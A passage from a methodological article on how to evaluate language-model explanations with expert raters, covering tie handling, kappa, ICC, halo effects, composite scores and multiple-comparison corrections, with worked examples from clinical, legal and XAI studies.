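The explanations concerned a model that uses 48 hours of measurements to predict whether an intensive care patient will die. The new method looks for recurring patterns inside the model, such as rising creatinine together with falling urine output, and a language model names each one (here, "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria"). For each patient, a language model then wrote an explanation of under 150 words from the five patterns that mattered most to the prediction. For the baseline, it used the 75 single measurements ranked highest by integrated gradients, the method in the radiology study. For both explanations, it also received the patient's full table of measurements.

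The clinicians, all specialists with at least ten years of experience, chose which of the two explanations had better reasoning in terms of clinical concepts, which would be more useful for deciding what to do next, and which was more faithful to its source. They could also call a tie. Each cell below gives wins for the new method, wins for the baseline, and ties.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Majority vote |
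|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept reasoning | 38 / 8 / 4 | 30 / 20 / 0 | 30 / 3 / 17 | 36 / 9 / 5 | 39 / 4 / 7 |
| Actionability | 24 / 5 / 21 | 22 / 22 / 6 | 23 / 15 / 12 | 25 / 10 / 15 | 23 / 9 / 18 |
| Faithfulness | 3 / 2 / 45 | 21 / 29 / 0 | 14 / 13 / 23 | 6 / 3 / 41 | 4 / 4 / 42 |

Mistaking the third number for wins would give a very different result, so we checked the order against another figure in the paper. Four raters form six pairs, which gives 300 comparisons between two raters on each criterion. The paper reports that neither rater chose a tie in 226 of those on concept reasoning. That is possible only if the third number counts ties, which would put the total between 222 and 235. The total could not exceed 214 if the second number counted ties, and the limit would be lower still if the first did.

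### What to do with ties

The usual sign test drops ties. On concept reasoning, it gives p below 0.001 for Raters 1, 3 and 4, and 0.20 for Rater 2. On actionability, p is 0.0005 for Rater 1, 0.017 for Rater 4, 0.26 for Rater 3 and 1 for Rater 2. No rater shows a significant preference on faithfulness, where Rater 1 has only five untied pairs, too few for a significant result.

The rule for ties can decide whether a result is significant. The majority vote on actionability shows this:

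| Rule | New method | Baseline | Share for the new method | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the 18 ties | 23 | 9 | 72% | 0.02 |
| Give each side half of them | 32 | 18 | 64% | 0.065 |
| Count them against the new method | 23 | 27 | 46% | 0.67 |

Dropping ties is correct when testing whether the new method is more likely to win than lose. Splitting them evenly between the methods leaves the lead at 14 pairs but treats all 50 results as coin tosses. This overstates how much the lead could vary by chance, so p is too high. Counting ties as losses for the new method tests whether it is better in more than half of all cases, which a hospital might want to know if switching methods is expensive. The 72% share leaves out the 18 patients for whom neither explanation won the vote, so a paper should report the number of ties next to the p-value.

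On concept reasoning, the majority vote favours the new method under all three rules, with p below 0.001 each time.

The raters clearly had different ideas of what counts as a tie. A clinician who calls a tie whenever two texts would lead to the same treatment will call many more ties than one who picks a winner on any difference. On faithfulness, Raters 1 and 4 must have both called a tie in at least 36 of the 50 pairs. In those pairs, neither explanation could win more than half of the four votes, so the 42 ties in the majority vote come largely from these two raters.

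A rater who never calls a tie has to guess when the texts are equally good, and guessing pulls the result towards 50–50. This may explain part, but probably not all, of Rater 2's narrow result on concept reasoning. If Rater 3 had decided the 17 ties by coin toss, the result would have been about 38 to 12, still far from Rater 2's 30 to 20. Researchers can reduce such differences by defining a tie in the instructions, for example as a pair where the rater would not mind which text a colleague received.

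### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who both prefer the new method in 80% of pairs will agree often even if they choose independently. Both will pick it in 64% of pairs and both will pick the baseline in 4%, which gives 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters exceed that level:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, calculated from how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative below that. If the two raters agreed on 70% of pairs, kappa would be only 0.02/0.32, or 0.06. For ordered categories, a weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

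Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. $p_o$ is the average agreement over all pairs of raters, and $p_e$ is calculated from all the raters' votes pooled together. On concept reasoning, 67% of the four clinicians' votes went to the new method, 20% went to the baseline, and 13% were ties. Chance agreement is therefore 0.67² + 0.20² + 0.13², or about 51%. The paper reports the kappas but not the observed agreement, which we can calculate from the kappas and the table of votes.

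| Criterion | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept reasoning | 52% | 51% | +0.04 |
| Actionability | 48% | 36% | +0.18 |
| Faithfulness | 36% | 40% | −0.06 |

The clinicians agreed most often on concept reasoning, but kappa is higher for actionability. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is high for concept reasoning because most votes went to the new method. A low kappa there doesn't contradict the overall preference. Three clinicians strongly preferred the new method and the fourth leaned towards it, but they differed about which patients were the exceptions.

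The researchers attribute the low kappas partly to the raters' different use of ties. As evidence, they report that on concept reasoning, where kappa was 0.04, two clinicians chose the same explanation in 153 of the 226 comparisons (68%) in which both picked a side. Chance would produce about 64%, given how often each clinician preferred the new method, so removing the ties barely improves agreement beyond chance. The researchers also suggest that many pairs were too close to call, which fits these numbers better.

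### Judging faithfulness from a text

A clinician can tell from the text alone whether an explanation makes medical sense, but not whether it describes what the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. In their view, human ratings measure plausibility, even if the rating form uses another name for it.

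The intensive-care study partly avoided this problem by showing the clinicians the analysis behind each text before they judged faithfulness, so they could check whether the text reported it accurately. They could not check whether the analysis was true of the model, because that requires experiments such as removing inputs and seeing how the prediction changes. Even these experiments are indirect measures, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

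The 42 ties therefore mean only that neither text won the vote on how well it followed its source, not that the explanations were equally faithful to the model they explained. The language model had also seen the full table of measurements in both conditions, and the researchers warn that its medical knowledge lets it write a fluent explanation from almost any source.

### Agreement on scores: alpha and the intraclass correlation

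For scores, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from all items. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, so alpha can treat the scale as ordinal. It also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Like kappa, it is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is at the chance level.

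The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences among the items. In the version that most of the studies below use,

$$\mathrm{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

These are variances of the scores themselves, not of paired differences as in the earlier formula. The subscript 1 means that the coefficient describes a single rater. Averaging over $k$ raters leaves the item variance as it is and divides the other two by $k$. Writing $\rho$ for the single-rater ICC, we get the Spearman–Brown formula:

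$$\mathrm{ICC}_k = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing*, published both versions. Seven language models explained 23 Japanese pathology reports for a newly arrived junior doctor. Five pathologists and three clinicians scored the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Among the pathologists, the highest single-rater ICC for any model was 0.138. For the mean of all five it was 0.444, as the formula predicts:

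$$\frac{5 \times 0.138}{1 + 4 \times 0.138} = \frac{0.690}{1.552} \approx 0.44$$

Among the three clinicians, the highest values were 0.226 and 0.466. In each case, the larger number measures how reliable the experts' average rating is, or roughly how closely it would match the average of another panel of the same size. It doesn't mean that the experts agreed better than the smaller number suggests. A paper that prints "ICC = 0.44" without saying which version it used could mislead readers by a factor of three. The study would have needed about 25 pathologists for the reliability of their average to reach 0.8. Even that estimate is optimistic, because 0.138 was the highest of seven results, each from only 23 cases.

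A low ICC can also mean that the explanations were about equally good. Suppose the rater and residual variances add up to 0.5. With an item variance of 0.08, the ICC is 0.08/0.58, or 0.14. If the same raters scored a more mixed set with an item variance of 1, the ICC would be 1/1.5, or 0.67. Kawai and colleagues calculated the ICC separately for each model, which removes any differences between models from the item variance.

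*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model relying only on its training with one that drew on a database of published evidence and attached citations to its claims. Two senior neurologists independently scored the same 11 texts, drawn from both systems, about two easily confused nerve diseases. On verifiability, meaning whether a reader could trace the claims to published sources, their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.60 and the single-rater ICC was 0.62. Some of this agreement comes from combining the two systems' texts, because only one system provided citations that a clinician could look up.

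The neurologists did not agree on whether the texts were safe for non-specialist doctors, with a rank correlation of −0.09 between their scores. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that senior clinicians disagree "structurally" about what a non-specialist can do safely. That is plausible, but with only 11 texts, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly −0.65 to 0.54, which doesn't rule out moderate agreement. Both neurologists gave the new system higher average safety scores, by 0.44 and 0.57 points across all the texts each rated, though neither difference was significant.

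### Stable averages despite low agreement

Researchers who find low agreement often say that they want to compare systems, not individual explanations. Random errors largely cancel out over many ratings, so the average can be reliable even if single ratings are not.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, provide good evidence for this. Sixty online workers rated the coherence of summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 7, with three workers rating each summary. Each article had five summaries, four by computer systems and one reference version. Agreement between workers was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22). The researchers then repeatedly split the ratings into two halves that shared neither workers nor articles, and compared the five systems' average scores in one half with those in the other. The average correlation (the split-half reliability) was 0.96.

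Few expert studies meet the conditions behind this result, which were about 30 workers in each half and large differences between systems, with averages from 3.52 to 5.25. With only three raters, personal preferences for a system do not average out. When Steen and Markert simulated studies in which the same three people rated everything and no system was better than another, ordinary t-tests gave a significant difference about 40% of the time.

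Four clinicians rated explanations in the intensive-care study. A clinician's net preference is their wins for the new method minus their wins for the baseline, divided by 50. On concept reasoning, the net preferences are 60%, 20%, 54% and 54%. They average 47%, and a t-test that treats each clinician as one observation gives a 95% interval from about 18% to 76% (p = 0.014). On actionability, the net preferences are 38%, 0%, 16% and 30% (p = 0.09). These results are some evidence that other clinicians would also prefer the new method for concept reasoning, and weaker evidence that they would for actionability. The t-test assumes normality, and a sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.125 with four raters.

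Measuring agreement requires several raters to judge the same items, but Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed number of ratings, comparisons between systems had more statistical power when each rater judged different items. A study with few specialists could give all of them a small shared set to measure agreement and divide the remaining cases among them.

### Noise and differences of professional opinion

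Averaging ratings is a good way to reduce noise from tiredness or careless reading, but it is less suitable if experts disagree because they want different things from an explanation.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to score 360 answers by language models to invented messages about mental health problems. The intraclass correlation coefficients, which measure agreement, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the criteria, below the 0.40 that the researchers cite as the usual minimum. On one criterion, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means the psychiatrists disagreed more than would be expected by chance. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, the topics where reliable judgement is most important.

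In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged in the conversation, and the third emphasised cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that an average of their scores is an arithmetic compromise. If one psychiatrist gives an answer 5 for its warmth and another gives it 1 because it doesn't mention a crisis line, the average of 3 makes the answer look mediocre, although neither of them rated it that way.

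The interviews make this explanation more convincing than the coefficients alone would. Still, people can come up with a principle to justify a score after giving it, and with three raters we can't tell whether a difference reflects a school of thought or a personal habit. The psychiatrists' scores also differed in a consistent direction, by up to 1.69 points. If that gap reflects general strictness, it lowers the ICC but cancels out of the paired differences used to compare two systems.

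In the neurology study, a trainee gave the system with citations an advantage of 0.67 points on verifiability, while the two senior neurologists gave it 1.65 and 1.30. The trainee's comments show that they marked the system down for citing facts that every experienced specialist knows. A family doctor who has never seen the disease might want those citations. More raters would not settle the disagreement, because the right score depends on who will read the explanation.

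Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of disagreement by having the experts judge some of the items again a few weeks later. If experts contradict their own earlier judgments as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is mostly noise. If each expert is consistent but disagrees with the others, the study should report each expert's results separately and explain what each was looking for.

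### Choosing compared with scoring

Asking raters to choose the better of two texts avoids some problems with ordinal scales. Raters don't need to decide how far apart 3 and 4 are, and differences in how they use the scale no longer matter. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that one person may give scores only between 0 and 10 on a 100-point scale while another stays between 90 and 100. Subtracting the baseline's score removes the difference in level, but raters who spread their scores widely still have more influence on the average. With choices, every rater's decision on a pair counts the same.

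It is less clear that choices are more reliable than scores. Steen and Markert also had workers rank the five summaries of each article from best to worst. Alpha rose from 0.22 with scores to 0.43 with ranks for coherence, but fell from 0.27 to 0.18 for repetitiveness. Most summaries contained no repetition and the workers could not call a tie, so much of the repetitiveness ranking was probably arbitrary. Choosing seems to work best when the texts differ visibly, and a tie option helps when they don't.

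A choice doesn't record how much better the chosen explanation is. The system in the earlier example, which made three quarters of explanations slightly clearer but invented a finding in the rest, would win 75% of the choices. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky similarly object that raters can prefer a system's texts more than half the time and still have good reason to reject the system because it sometimes fails badly.

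A choice between two explanations also doesn't show whether either is good. In the pathology study, a 4 meant that an explanation was usable after minor changes in wording, and a 2 meant that it contained medically important errors or needed major revision. Only a quarter to a third of the ratings were 4 or 5. If Kawai and colleagues had asked only which model's explanation was better, they would have found a winner but not learned that most of the explanations needed substantial work. The clinicians in the intensive-care study also scored the names of 30 patterns that the method had found, and 78% of these ratings were 4 or 5. That is better evidence of the names' quality than any number of wins would be.

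A study can collect both comparative and absolute judgements with little extra work. The expert picks the better text or declares a tie, notes whether the difference is slight or large, and then marks each text as usable or not.

### How the baseline shapes the result

A choice is relative, so a weak baseline can make almost any method look good. In *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*, Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict whether a patient would have a particular disease at their next hospital visit and to explain its prediction. The training explanations came from a larger model with access to a knowledge graph, a database of links between diseases, symptoms, drugs and genes. In 115 cases, two raters chose between the trained model's explanation and one from the same model without this training. They preferred the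 trained model's explanation in 96.5% of cases for clarity, 94.8% for relevance and 98.3% for correctness.

These percentages are far higher than those in the intensive-care study, but the baseline was much easier to beat. On the prediction task, the untrained model was right 47% of the time and the trained one about 85%. The raters saw the true outcome next to the two explanations. If the models' errors were independent, the trained model alone was right in about 45% of the pairs, and the untrained model alone in about 7%. An explanation for a wrong answer will usually seem less sound, so the raters probably preferred the trained model's explanations partly because its predictions were more often correct.

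The comparison also can't show whether the knowledge graph helped, although the paper emphasises it. The baseline had neither the graph nor any training on the task, and training on ordinary explanations might have produced most of the improvement. Wang and colleagues did train a version without the graph and found that it ranked patients by risk less accurately, but they didn't show its explanations to the raters. We also can't learn much about agreement between the two raters, because they had only five of the 115 cases in common. One, a professor of medicine, judged 65 cases, and the other, a doctoral student in biomedical informatics, judged 55.

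The intensive-care researchers tested their own baseline more thoroughly, but with a language model instead of the clinicians as judge. In the original comparison, the model rated the new method's concept reasoning better by 33 to 15, with two ties.

| Change to the comparison | New method | Baseline | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Remove the names and descriptions of the patterns | 24 | 23 | 3 |
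| Group the baseline's measurements by organ system | 27 | 21 | 2 |
| Let a language model summarise the baseline's measurements first | 11 | 39 | 0 |

The new method's advantage disappears without the names. When a language model first grouped the baseline's measurements into concepts for each patient, the baseline won clearly. The researchers object that such a summary can use any wording that suits the patient, while their method must reuse a fixed set of patterns. They consider grouping by organ system a fairer test, but the new method's lead in that test is not significant (p = 0.47).

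The criterion also favoured the new method, because it rewarded identifying groups of variables that change together "rather than listing individual abnormalities", and the baseline's source was a list of individual measurements. These results may not apply to clinicians, because the judge agreed with them on individual pairs about as often as expected by chance. But they suggest that much of the clinicians' preference could come from giving the language model named concepts to write about, which a simple summary can also provide.

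A study of this kind therefore needs at least two baselines. One should be the best explanation readers could otherwise get, to show whether the new method is worth adopting. The other should be the new method without the component the researchers claim as their contribution, to show whether that component caused any improvement.

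## Different scores on different criteria: fluency, completeness and factual accuracy

A new method can score higher than its baseline on one criterion and lower on another. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) found this in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), when they compared two ways of answering questions about a computer's decisions. They selected 20 dialogues from an earlier study, in which people asked a program about its loan decisions and diabetes risk assessments, and the program answered by filling in templates. They then had one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models write a new answer for each dialogue from the same information.

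Nine experts (all AI researchers or practitioners in explainable AI) and 11 laypeople rated both answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The "usefulness" rating measured whether raters felt the answer helped them understand the decision, not whether it helped them do anything better.

| | Experts: template | Experts: model | Difference | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: model | Difference |
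|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | +1.07 | 2.96 | 4.33 | +1.37 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | +0.76 | 3.29 | 4.26 | +0.97 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | +1.26 | 2.49 | 3.94 | +1.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | −0.72 | 3.59 | 3.79 | +0.20 |

Seven of the eight differences have p below 0.01. The exception is the laypeople's rating of factual correctness (p = 0.42). According to the abstract, laypeople rated the model's answers as more accurate, but chance could easily explain the 0.20-point difference.

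Feustel and colleagues report no effect sizes or standard deviations, so readers have only the differences in points. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two separate groups of ratings, but these ratings were paired because each person rated both answers to a question. The test also requires independent ratings, but the 125 expert ratings per system came from nine people, only three of whom rated all 20 dialogues.

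### What expertise adds

The two groups gave the model's answers almost the same average score for factual correctness, 3.82 and 3.79, but the experts scored the templates nearly a point higher than the other group did. So the experts gave more credit to answers that were accurate but badly written.

Experts were much harsher on answers that described a bar chart of SHAP scores, which show how much each input contributed. The researchers had flipped the chart's axis to make it easier for laypeople to read, and the model sometimes failed to account for this and got the direction of an effect wrong. Experts gave these answers 2.35 for factual correctness, compared with 3.29 from laypeople. Only 20 of the experts' 125 ratings of the model were for SHAP answers, but these account for about half of its deficit against the template. Without them, the deficit shrinks from 0.72 to 0.44 points. When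 the model only had to rephrase a text about diabetes or credit, experts rated it about as accurate as the template (4.60 versus 4.52).

These scores are still opinions about accuracy. Even the three most consistent experts agreed on factual correctness barely more often than they would by chance. The SHAP result is more convincing than the others because the researchers could identify a specific mistake.

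Experts can judge accuracy better if they look things up. In *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)*, Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain 42 terms from United States statutes, such as "navigation equipment". GPT-4 received only the statute in the baseline condition, and in the treatment condition it also received sentences about the term from court decisions. Two legal scholars, both co-authors, compared 84 pairs of explanations on five criteria and checked whether each cited case existed.

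The scholars usually preferred the treatment. They sometimes preferred the baseline, most often for clarity, but never for factuality. The baseline's explanations looked very good, and most of the cases they cited were real, but the model had often invented their contents. A reader who judged only the writing would have missed this. The scholars found no invented cases in the treatment's explanations, though one relied on a dissenting opinion and another on an overturned decision.

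The study reports no significance tests. If we count each of the 42 terms as one observation, the baseline's zero wins on factuality are compatible with a true win rate of up to about 7%. Each term had only one annotator, so we can't tell whether the two scholars would have agreed.

Other studies also find that experts are more critical than laypeople, but in many of them the two groups used different criteria. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, five physicians saw clear differences between three models' answers to medical questions, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. The physicians scored accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the answer. For one model, ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete.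 This could reflect a real conflict between the criteria rather than the laypeople's lack of medical knowledge.

In *Effect of large language model assistance on undergraduate art history question-answering performance* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), nine students gave a model's explanations a median score of 5 out of 5, and three instructors gave them a median of 4. The students rated qualities such as clarity while the instructors rated qualities such as correct terminology, so the researchers described the difference but did not test it statistically. Two instructors also answered the study's 104 multiple-choice questions and got 72% and 67% right, compared with 96% for the model. An expert who doesn't know the answer to a question can't reliably rate an explanation's accuracy from memory, so a study should give raters a source to check against.

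### How a good impression spreads

In the dialogue study, laypeople gave the templates low scores for coherence and usefulness, and fairly low scores for accuracy. The clumsy wording may have made the facts seem less reliable. Psychologists call this a horn effect, the opposite of a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. But laypeople who couldn't tell whether an answer was accurate might have chosen a score near the middle of the scale, and the averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

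*Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) reports that lay readers preferred texts by language models even though these scored lower on measures derived from expert advice on health communication. The researchers suggest that clear structure and a neutral tone made the texts seem complete and professional.

If a halo effect is strong, several criteria measure the same thing. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 online shoppers to compare two explanations of why a product review was probably fake or genuine. One was a text by a language model, and the other highlighted words in the review. The shoppers preferred the text on all six criteria, but five of these (satisfaction, understandability, trust, decision support and persuasiveness) correlated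 with each other at 0.87 to 0.99. Satisfaction and understandability, which correlated at 0.99, were statistically almost the same measure. The researchers see this as consistent with a halo effect and warn against reading much into which criterion improved most.

The sixth criterion, mental effort, correlated with the others at only 0.21 to 0.35. Mental effort may be a separate quality, but it was also the only criterion with questions worded so that choosing an explanation meant criticising it. Some participants may not have noticed that the wording was reversed.

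A high correlation between criteria doesn't by itself prove a halo effect, because a text that is good in one respect is often good in others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay grading, defines halo as the correlation that remains after accounting for real differences in quality. This remainder is hard to estimate. For the same human graders, estimates ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another that also included language models as graders.

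Human raters can judge some criteria separately. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, human ratings of simplicity and preserved meaning correlated at only 0.25, while language models' ratings of the two correlated at more than 0.8. But a correlation can also be low because scores on one criterion barely vary. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), which evaluates computer-written feedback for students, found that clarity was almost unrelated to the other criteria because nearly every text scored close to the maximum for clarity. Current models write so fluently that a clarity score may no longer distinguish between them.

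Rating one criterion at a time may reduce the halo effect. Sunkavalli had six language models score each criterion in a separate request instead of all at once, and the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Human experts could similarly score every text for accuracy before scoring any for clarity, though this would take longer and they might still remember their first impressions. A study could also assign different experts to different criteria.

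Researchers can measure the halo effect directly by changing one quality and leaving the others alone. For example, they could rewrite some template answers in fluent prose without changing any facts. If the accuracy ratings rise, the wording has influenced them. They could also put a known error into a few well-written explanations and count how many experts lower the accuracy score.

### Opposite changes in one composite score

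Researchers often add scores on several criteria together to get a single result. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can hide differences between the criteria. A hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a patient's stay. Although these texts are summaries rather than explanations, doctors rated them in much the same way.

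For each of 100 hospital stays, the researchers compared text written by the patient's own doctors with a language model's draft. Ten doctors in training edited both versions, with three minutes for each. Eight senior doctors, who didn't know which version came from the model, then compared the edited texts on four criteria. Two of them judged each pair, which gave 200 evaluations. The researchers coded "slightly better" as 5 points and "significantly better" as 10, with positive numbers favouring the model's version.

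| Criterion | Average difference | Published p |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | +3.00 | below 0.001 |
| Concise | −1.02 | 0.20 |
| Cohesive | +0.70 | 0.60 |
| Free of invented content | −0.98 | 0.002 |
| Composite (sum of the four) | +1.70 | 0.46 |

The edited model drafts were more complete but contained more invented or incorrect content. Both differences are statistically significant, but the difference in composite score is not, because the two partly cancel out. Small and colleagues write that the doctors perceived the two versions as equal in overall quality. A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that they did, and a hospital that read only this claim wouldn't learn that completeness and accuracy had changed.

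The average of −0.98 is about a fifth of the step from "even" to "slightly better". In the 200 individual evaluations, the doctors saw no difference in 129, found more invented content in the model's version in 52 and found more in the physicians' version in 19. Most of the 52 differences favoring the physicians were slight, and the doctors attributed many of the errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. The researchers didn't assess whether any of the errors could have harmed a patient. The drafts came from models released in 2023, so newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind.

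The composite gives every criterion the same weight. If freedom from invented content has weight $w$ and the other three criteria each have weight 1, the composite is

$$3.00 - 1.02 + 0.70 - 0.98w = 2.68 - 0.98w$$

| Weight of invented content | Composite | Version with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.68 | Model |
| 1 | +1.70 | Model |
| 2.7 | about 0 | Neither |
| 5 | −2.22 | Physicians |

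A doctor who considers an invented diagnosis five times as serious as a comparable loss of completeness would prefer the physicians' versions. The ratings can't settle which weight is right, because that depends on how much harm each kind of fault does and who bears it. Equal weights are also a value judgement, since they treat a slight omission and a slight inaccuracy as equally bad. Researchers who want a composite score should choose the weights before seeing the ratings, explain them, and publish the separate scores so that readers can apply their own weights.

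Combining several scores into one is easier to defend when they measure the same quality. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) checked whether this was true of six scores that language models had given to written work. Correlations between the scores ranged from weakly negative to 0.21, so the researchers interpreted each score separately.

When a fault is so serious that good scores on other criteria can't make up for it, a minimum standard works better than a weight. A hospital could reject every text that contains a dangerous fabrication, compare only the rest on completeness and style, and report how many of each system's texts it rejected.

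### Five criteria, five chances of a false positive

Separate results for each criterion avoid the problem with composites but require more tests. If there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive in five independent tests at the 0.05 level is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

Small and colleagues adjusted for multiple comparisons with the Šidák correction, which replaces each p-value with $1-(1-p)^5$. Their published p-values seem to be the corrected ones, because a t-test on the published average and standard deviation for conciseness gives p of about 0.02, far below the 0.20 in the table. Working backwards from 0.20 gives an uncorrected p of about 0.04, so without the correction they could have reported that the model's versions were significantly less concise. The composite's p would have been about 0.12 instead of 0.46.

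Suppose a study of five criteria gives p-values of 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20. Four of them are below 0.05. Holm's method, introduced in the first section, stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

| p | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Significant |
| 0.012 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| 0.03 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Not significant, so stop |
| 0.04 | – | Not significant |
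| 0.20 | – | Not significant |

Only two results survive. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/5, would keep only the result with p = 0.008.

Holm's method can relax the threshold without losing its protection against false positives. Suppose that $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true. When the method reaches the smallest of their p-values, it can have rejected only false null hypotheses, so at least $m_0$ hypotheses remain and the threshold is at most $0.05/m_0$. Each of the $m_0$ true null hypotheses has at most a $0.05/m_0$ chance of a p-value that small, so the chance of any false positive is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

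Naveed and colleagues also used a correction for the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The usual version orders the five p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones. In the example, four results remain significant because the fourth p-value, 0.04, just meets its threshold. This method suits a search for criteria that deserve a follow-up study, but Holm's is safer if a single false positive could lead a hospital to buy the wrong system.

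A correction needs to cover all the comparisons that could have supported the claim. The main results table in the dialogue study has 16 p-values, because the researchers also tested factual correctness separately for four types of explanation, and they mention no correction. Ten of these p-values are below 0.05. The largest of the ten is 0.013, for the experts' view that the model's example-based answers were less accurate than the templates. It would not be significant under Holm's method, which would require at most 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The other nine are reported only as "<0.01", which is too imprecise to check. Zhang and colleagues took another reasonable approach in their secondary analyses, where they left the p-values uncorrected but called them exploratory.

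### Correlated criteria

The 23% figure assumes independent tests. If five criteria correlated perfectly, they would all give the same result, and the chance of a false positive would be 5%. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the chance would be about 10%. Holm's method remains valid in these cases but is stricter than necessary, so it will miss more real differences.

Correlation also affects how much weight several significant results deserve. In the study of fake reviews, the five results favouring the new method are closer to one general preference that the researchers measured five times than to five separate pieces of evidence.

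Readers can sometimes estimate the correlation between criteria from published figures, because the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances. In the hospital study, the four criteria have standard deviations of 5.28, 6.08, 6.14 and 3.53. If they were uncorrelated, the composite would have a standard deviation of 10.7. The published value is 14.2, which implies an average correlation of about 0.27. Doctors who preferred a text on one criterion therefore tended to prefer it on the others, even though the averages for completeness and invented content moved in opposite directions. This may be because of a halo effect or because some texts really were better overall. The correlation also made the composite less precise, and so less likely to be significant.

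### Choosing the main criterion in advance

Researchers can avoid much of the problem of testing several criteria by naming one as primary before they collect any ratings. They test it at the 0.05 level without correcting for multiple comparisons and treat the other criteria as secondary. For example, Small and colleagues' primary outcome was the percentage of each text that the doctors in training changed, and the quality ratings were secondary. The percentage changed was 31.5% for the model's drafts and 44.8% for the physicians' texts.

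Researchers have to choose the primary criterion before they see the results, because the choice can determine the winner. In the dialogue study, the model wins if the criterion is usefulness, and the templates win if it is factual correctness as judged by experts. A team that chose after seeing the results could support either conclusion. If the choice is recorded in a dated public plan, readers can check that it was made beforehand.

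The primary criterion should be the one that would change what readers do. If a doctor will rely on an explanation without checking it, this is probably accuracy. If a specialist will check the explanation anyway, it could be completeness, since a missing fact may be harder to notice than a wrong one.

If one criterion isn't enough, researchers can require success on two, for example that the new texts are more complete and no more than a set margin less accurate. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a false positive on one criterion can't support the claim without success on the other. It does need a larger sample, because with 80% power on each of two independent criteria, the chance of succeeding on both is only 64%.

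In the hospital study, the model's versions would pass the test for completeness. For invented content, the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to −0.5 points if we treat the 200 evaluations as independent. The model's versions would therefore fail with a margin of 1 point and pass with a margin of 2, so the researchers would have to decide in advance how much additional invented content they could accept to get a more complete record.

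## Highly rated explanations and better decisions: tests with radiologists and other readers

The amount of invented content a hospital can accept depends on what doctors do after reading an explanation, and ratings don't measure that. Researchers can measure it by giving readers a task with a known answer, randomly assigning each reader one kind of explanation, and counting correct answers.

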